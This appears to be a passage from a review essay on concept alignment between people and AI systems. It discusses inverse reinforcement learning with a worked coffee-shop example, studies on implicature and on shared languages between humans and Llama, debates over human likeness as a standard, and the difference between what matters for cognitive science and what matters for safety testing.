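Rane and colleagues (2024) think such differences could prevent AI systems from learning human values. They compare the problem to a conversation between a follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton. Both would use the word "motion", but the Aristotelian would be explaining changes of quality and the Newtonian the mechanics of projectiles. The two would have trouble agreeing on which questions physics should try to answer.

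Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, had earlier given the argument a mathematical form. They used inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers what a person wants from what the person does. The observer considers possible rewards R, which stand in for the person's values, and asks how likely each would be to produce the path the person took:

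P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) × P(R)

To calculate P(path | R), the standard method assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the situation. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption. Their observer also infers T̃, the person's own, possibly simplified, picture of which actions lead where:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and can choose between a bakery and a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she may not know that.

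Suppose an observer watches her in three neighbourhoods. In the first two, the bakery is in a courtyard like this, and she goes to the restaurant. In the third, both places open onto the street, and she goes to the bakery. Suppose she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and always picks the restaurant when she thinks she can't reach the bakery. These numbers are invented. Suppose too that the four possibilities in the table are equally likely before the observer sees any of these choices.

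| Alice prefers | Knows the buildings are unlocked | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| Restaurant | No | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

The standard observer assumes that Alice knows about the buildings, so it compares only 0.009 with 0.081 and concludes that there is a 90% probability that she prefers the restaurant. An observer that considers all four rows concludes that she prefers the bakery, with a probability of 0.909 / 1.09, or about 83%. Both observers saw the same three choices, but the standard observer got her values wrong because it was wrong about what she knew.

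The third neighbourhood matters a great deal. If the observer had seen only the first two visits, even the better method would have favoured the restaurant, at about 64%. Allowing for a person's concepts doesn't reveal her values unless she also faces a choice in which those concepts don't get in the way. (The observer could also ask her.)

Rane and colleagues also give a formula for how far apart the results of the two observers' plans can be:

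gap ≤ γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

γ sets how much later rewards count, |R|max is the size of the largest reward, and the last term is the largest mismatch between what an action does and what the person expects. The limit rises steeply as γ approaches 1. If someone believes an open door is locked, the mismatch is 2, the highest possible value. With γ at 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, the limit is 180, but no gap could exceed 20 because total rewards must lie between −10 and 10. In a case like Alice's, the formula therefore allows a large error but doesn't show that one occurs.

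Simulations provide better evidence. Rane and colleagues built mazes that had two goals and blocks with passable gaps, called notches. A simulated walker whose picture of the maze left out the notches reached its preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The standard program inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred the other goal, while the program that also took the walker's picture of the maze into account inferred the preference correctly. When the walker's picture included the notches, both programs did about equally well.

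### Do people make the same allowance?

One hundred people watched replays of the same paths and said whether each walker had realised that the notches were passable and which goal the walker preferred. Between 98% and 99% got the preference right in the three easier scenarios, and 70% in the hard one, where guessing would give 50%. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the fuller program's and 0.76 with the standard program's, but each correlation comes from only four scenarios.

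The instructions told participants that a walker might overlook the notches and so think a goal was out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that most people can take someone's limited understanding into account after a reminder, though 30% still got the preference wrong. It doesn't show how often people consider that limited understanding without a reminder.

The results also support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. The successful program inferred Alice's concepts and values together, so it didn't have to align the concepts first. It also didn't have to share her picture of the town. It could represent the building as unlocked as long as it allowed for her not knowing that. But a program with no concept of a locked building couldn't have considered that possibility. An AI system therefore seems to need concepts close enough to a person's to describe how that person sees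 a situation, even if the system represents the situation differently. The researchers supplied the relevant concept by hand, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless features that a person might overlook.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) also puts shared representations before shared values, though as the order in which to work on them. It concedes that current training methods, such as learning from human preferences, work where people and the system already represent the situation in compatible ways. On this view, the methods are most likely to fail in unfamiliar situations.

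There is still little direct evidence that human-like concepts help models learn or follow human values. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) reports that models with more human-like representations learned human values more safely and efficiently. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) cites work in which researchers found a dimension related to honesty inside a model and shifted it to make the model behave more honestly, and suggests that human-like internal structure could help. This is weak evidence, because the researchers adjusted a structure the model already had and didn't make it more human-like.

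Shared concepts are also not enough for shared values. A confidence trickster may understand exactly how a victim sees the world.

### Does handling implicature make conversations better?

Misreading what someone means causes practical problems even when nobody's deepest values are at stake. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) tested whether people prefer a model's replies when it has information about what the user wants. They wrote 30 messages. Some implied that the user wanted information, some implied that the user wanted guidance, such as "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing," and the rest mainly expressed a feeling, such as "I feel so relieved today."

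When 51 people sorted the messages by kind, any two of them chose the same label 61% of the time on average. GPT-4o matched the most common human label for 26 of the 30 messages, while GPT-3.5 matched it for only 10, the number expected from guessing.

In the main experiment, five models replied to each message with and without a short instruction about what the user wanted. For a message that expressed a feeling, for example, the instruction was to acknowledge the feeling. Eighty-four people rated replies for relevance and quality from 1 to 5. The instruction raised relevance by about 0.2 to 0.4 points, depending on the kind of message. It raised quality by 0.3 to 0.4 points for messages that sought guidance or expressed feelings, but by less than 0.1 for messages that sought information.

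These modest gains came from telling the models what the user meant, so the models didn't have to infer it, as Hota and Jokinen acknowledge. Hota and Jokinen also didn't try giving the models an instruction meant for a different kind of message. If advice to "provide actionable steps" improves almost any reply, part of the gain had nothing to do with implicature. The raters judged other people's imagined conversations, so the effect on someone who really needs help with a laptop could be larger or smaller.

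In a follow-up, 29 people compared pairs of replies and preferred the one written with the instruction 67.6% of the time. This probably overstates the general preference, because the researchers drew the ten pairs from those with the largest differences in the earlier ratings.

A system that infers what people leave unsaid can infer too much. For example, someone who says that work has been exhausting may not want advice about changing jobs. Hota and Jokinen warn that such guesses can feel presumptuous or intrusive, and suggest studying when a system should ask instead. Because agreement between people is only 61%, asking will often be the sensible choice.

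### Languages that people and models build together

People rarely settle a misunderstanding in a single message. Rane and colleagues (2024) argue that people align their concepts by adapting to each other as they talk, and that AI systems will need to do the same.

*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of adaptation with a referential game, in which a speaker names a target and a listener has to pick it out from three other items. The items varied in shape, colour and number, with three values of each, making 27 combinations. Players first learned invented names, such as "watopo", for 15 of them. They then played four rounds, in which they were free to change the names, and finally named all 27.

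There were 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of players that were both the language model Llama 3 70B, and 15 mixed pairs. The human pairs chose the right item 52% of the time in the first round and 80% in the last. Mixed pairs finished at about 66%, lower than both other groups. Nine of the 15 people in mixed pairs believed the researchers' claim that their partner was human.

Human pairs also ended up with more distinct names for the 27 items than model pairs did, about 23 (roughly 84%) compared with about 17 (roughly 62%). The models' names were longer and followed a more fixed order. Mixed pairs used shorter and more varied names than model pairs, and their names were closer overall to those of human pairs.

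The researchers attribute these results to the learning biases of people and models, and suggest that the model was the more flexible partner. Other explanations are possible. The model had its vocabulary in the prompt throughout the game, while people had to remember theirs and could reproduce only 10% of the names after the initial training. A person also gave half of the names in each mixed pair, so the shared vocabulary would have moved towards the human pattern even if the model hadn't adapted.

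The game is also better evidence about words than about concepts. The prompt described each item to the model by its shape, colour and number, so both players already divided the items up in the same way and only had to agree on names. For a harder test, the researchers could show the model pictures and let it describe them in its own way. A pair might then agree on a name for every item they had seen, but discover that they meant different things by a name when they applied it to a new item.

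Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend training models through interaction with people and rewarding successful communication. The results give some reason to try this, since two models without a human partner moved towards a vocabulary that suited them better than it suited people.

### Is human likeness the right standard?

All these comparisons treat human answers as the standard. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, objects that most tests of pragmatics come from theories about people. Grice's theory assumes speakers who reason, cooperate and care about truth, whereas a language model's output depends on which words are probable. A test of whether a model follows Grice's maxims may therefore measure how well it fits a theory of human speakers. Gvoždiak prefers probabilistic theories such as the rational speech act model, which treat meaning as a matter of degree and communication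 as a way of reaching a goal.

Millière and Rathkopf raise a related objection to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks a skill if it doesn't exercise it the way people do. A model with a general method for adding can add, even if no person uses that method, whereas a model that has only memorised a table of sums can't. On this view, researchers can use human abilities to decide what to look for first, but shouldn't make them part of the definition of success.

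The best reply is that a standard can be human without requiring a human-like mechanism. If a user tells an assistant "I'm getting cold" and means that it should turn up the heating, the right interpretation is whatever the user meant, however the assistant arrives at it. Gvoždiak's alternative doesn't avoid this standard, since the rational speech act model began as an account of how people understand one another, and researchers judge it by how well it predicts people's answers. The objection has more force when no person takes part. Two programs that exchange data don't need human irony, although the people who supervise them still need to be able to follow what they are doing.

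Rane and colleagues make a similar distinction. They note that the Go program AlphaGo won with a move that its opponent said no human would have made. Such a departure from human behavior is welcome in a game or in scientific discovery, but they argue that when a self-driving car makes mistakes no human driver would normally make, those mistakes are dangerous, partly because nobody expects them.

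### What matters for cognitive science and for safety

Whether a result is encouraging depends on what it is used for. GPT-4o did better on irony when given a summary of Grice's theory. A cognitive scientist can conclude that the model already had much of the relevant knowledge, which is a reason not to say that the concept is missing. For someone deciding whether to let GPT-4o answer messages from distressed users, the score without the summary matters more, because those users won't explain Grice first and will get wrong answers when the model doesn't use what it knows.

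The same goes for problems with the test format. If a model fails only when it has to answer with a single letter, a cognitive scientist should change the test, but users will still encounter the failure if the finished product requires single-letter answers.

Many differences that interest a cognitive scientist hardly matter for safety. If a model rates "party" as less exciting than people do, the difference may reveal something about what one can learn from text, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone unless another system uses the ratings to make decisions.

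Cognitive scientists can also learn much from averages, while safety often depends on rare cases. A model that understands 99.9% of requests as people do will misunderstand about 1,000 in every million. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences, so a safety test has to concentrate on the cases where a misunderstanding would do the most harm, even if they are rare in ordinary use. Rane and colleagues give the example of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. In their account, the system had no concept of someone crossing there. A test that used only people on crosswalks would not have revealed the problem.
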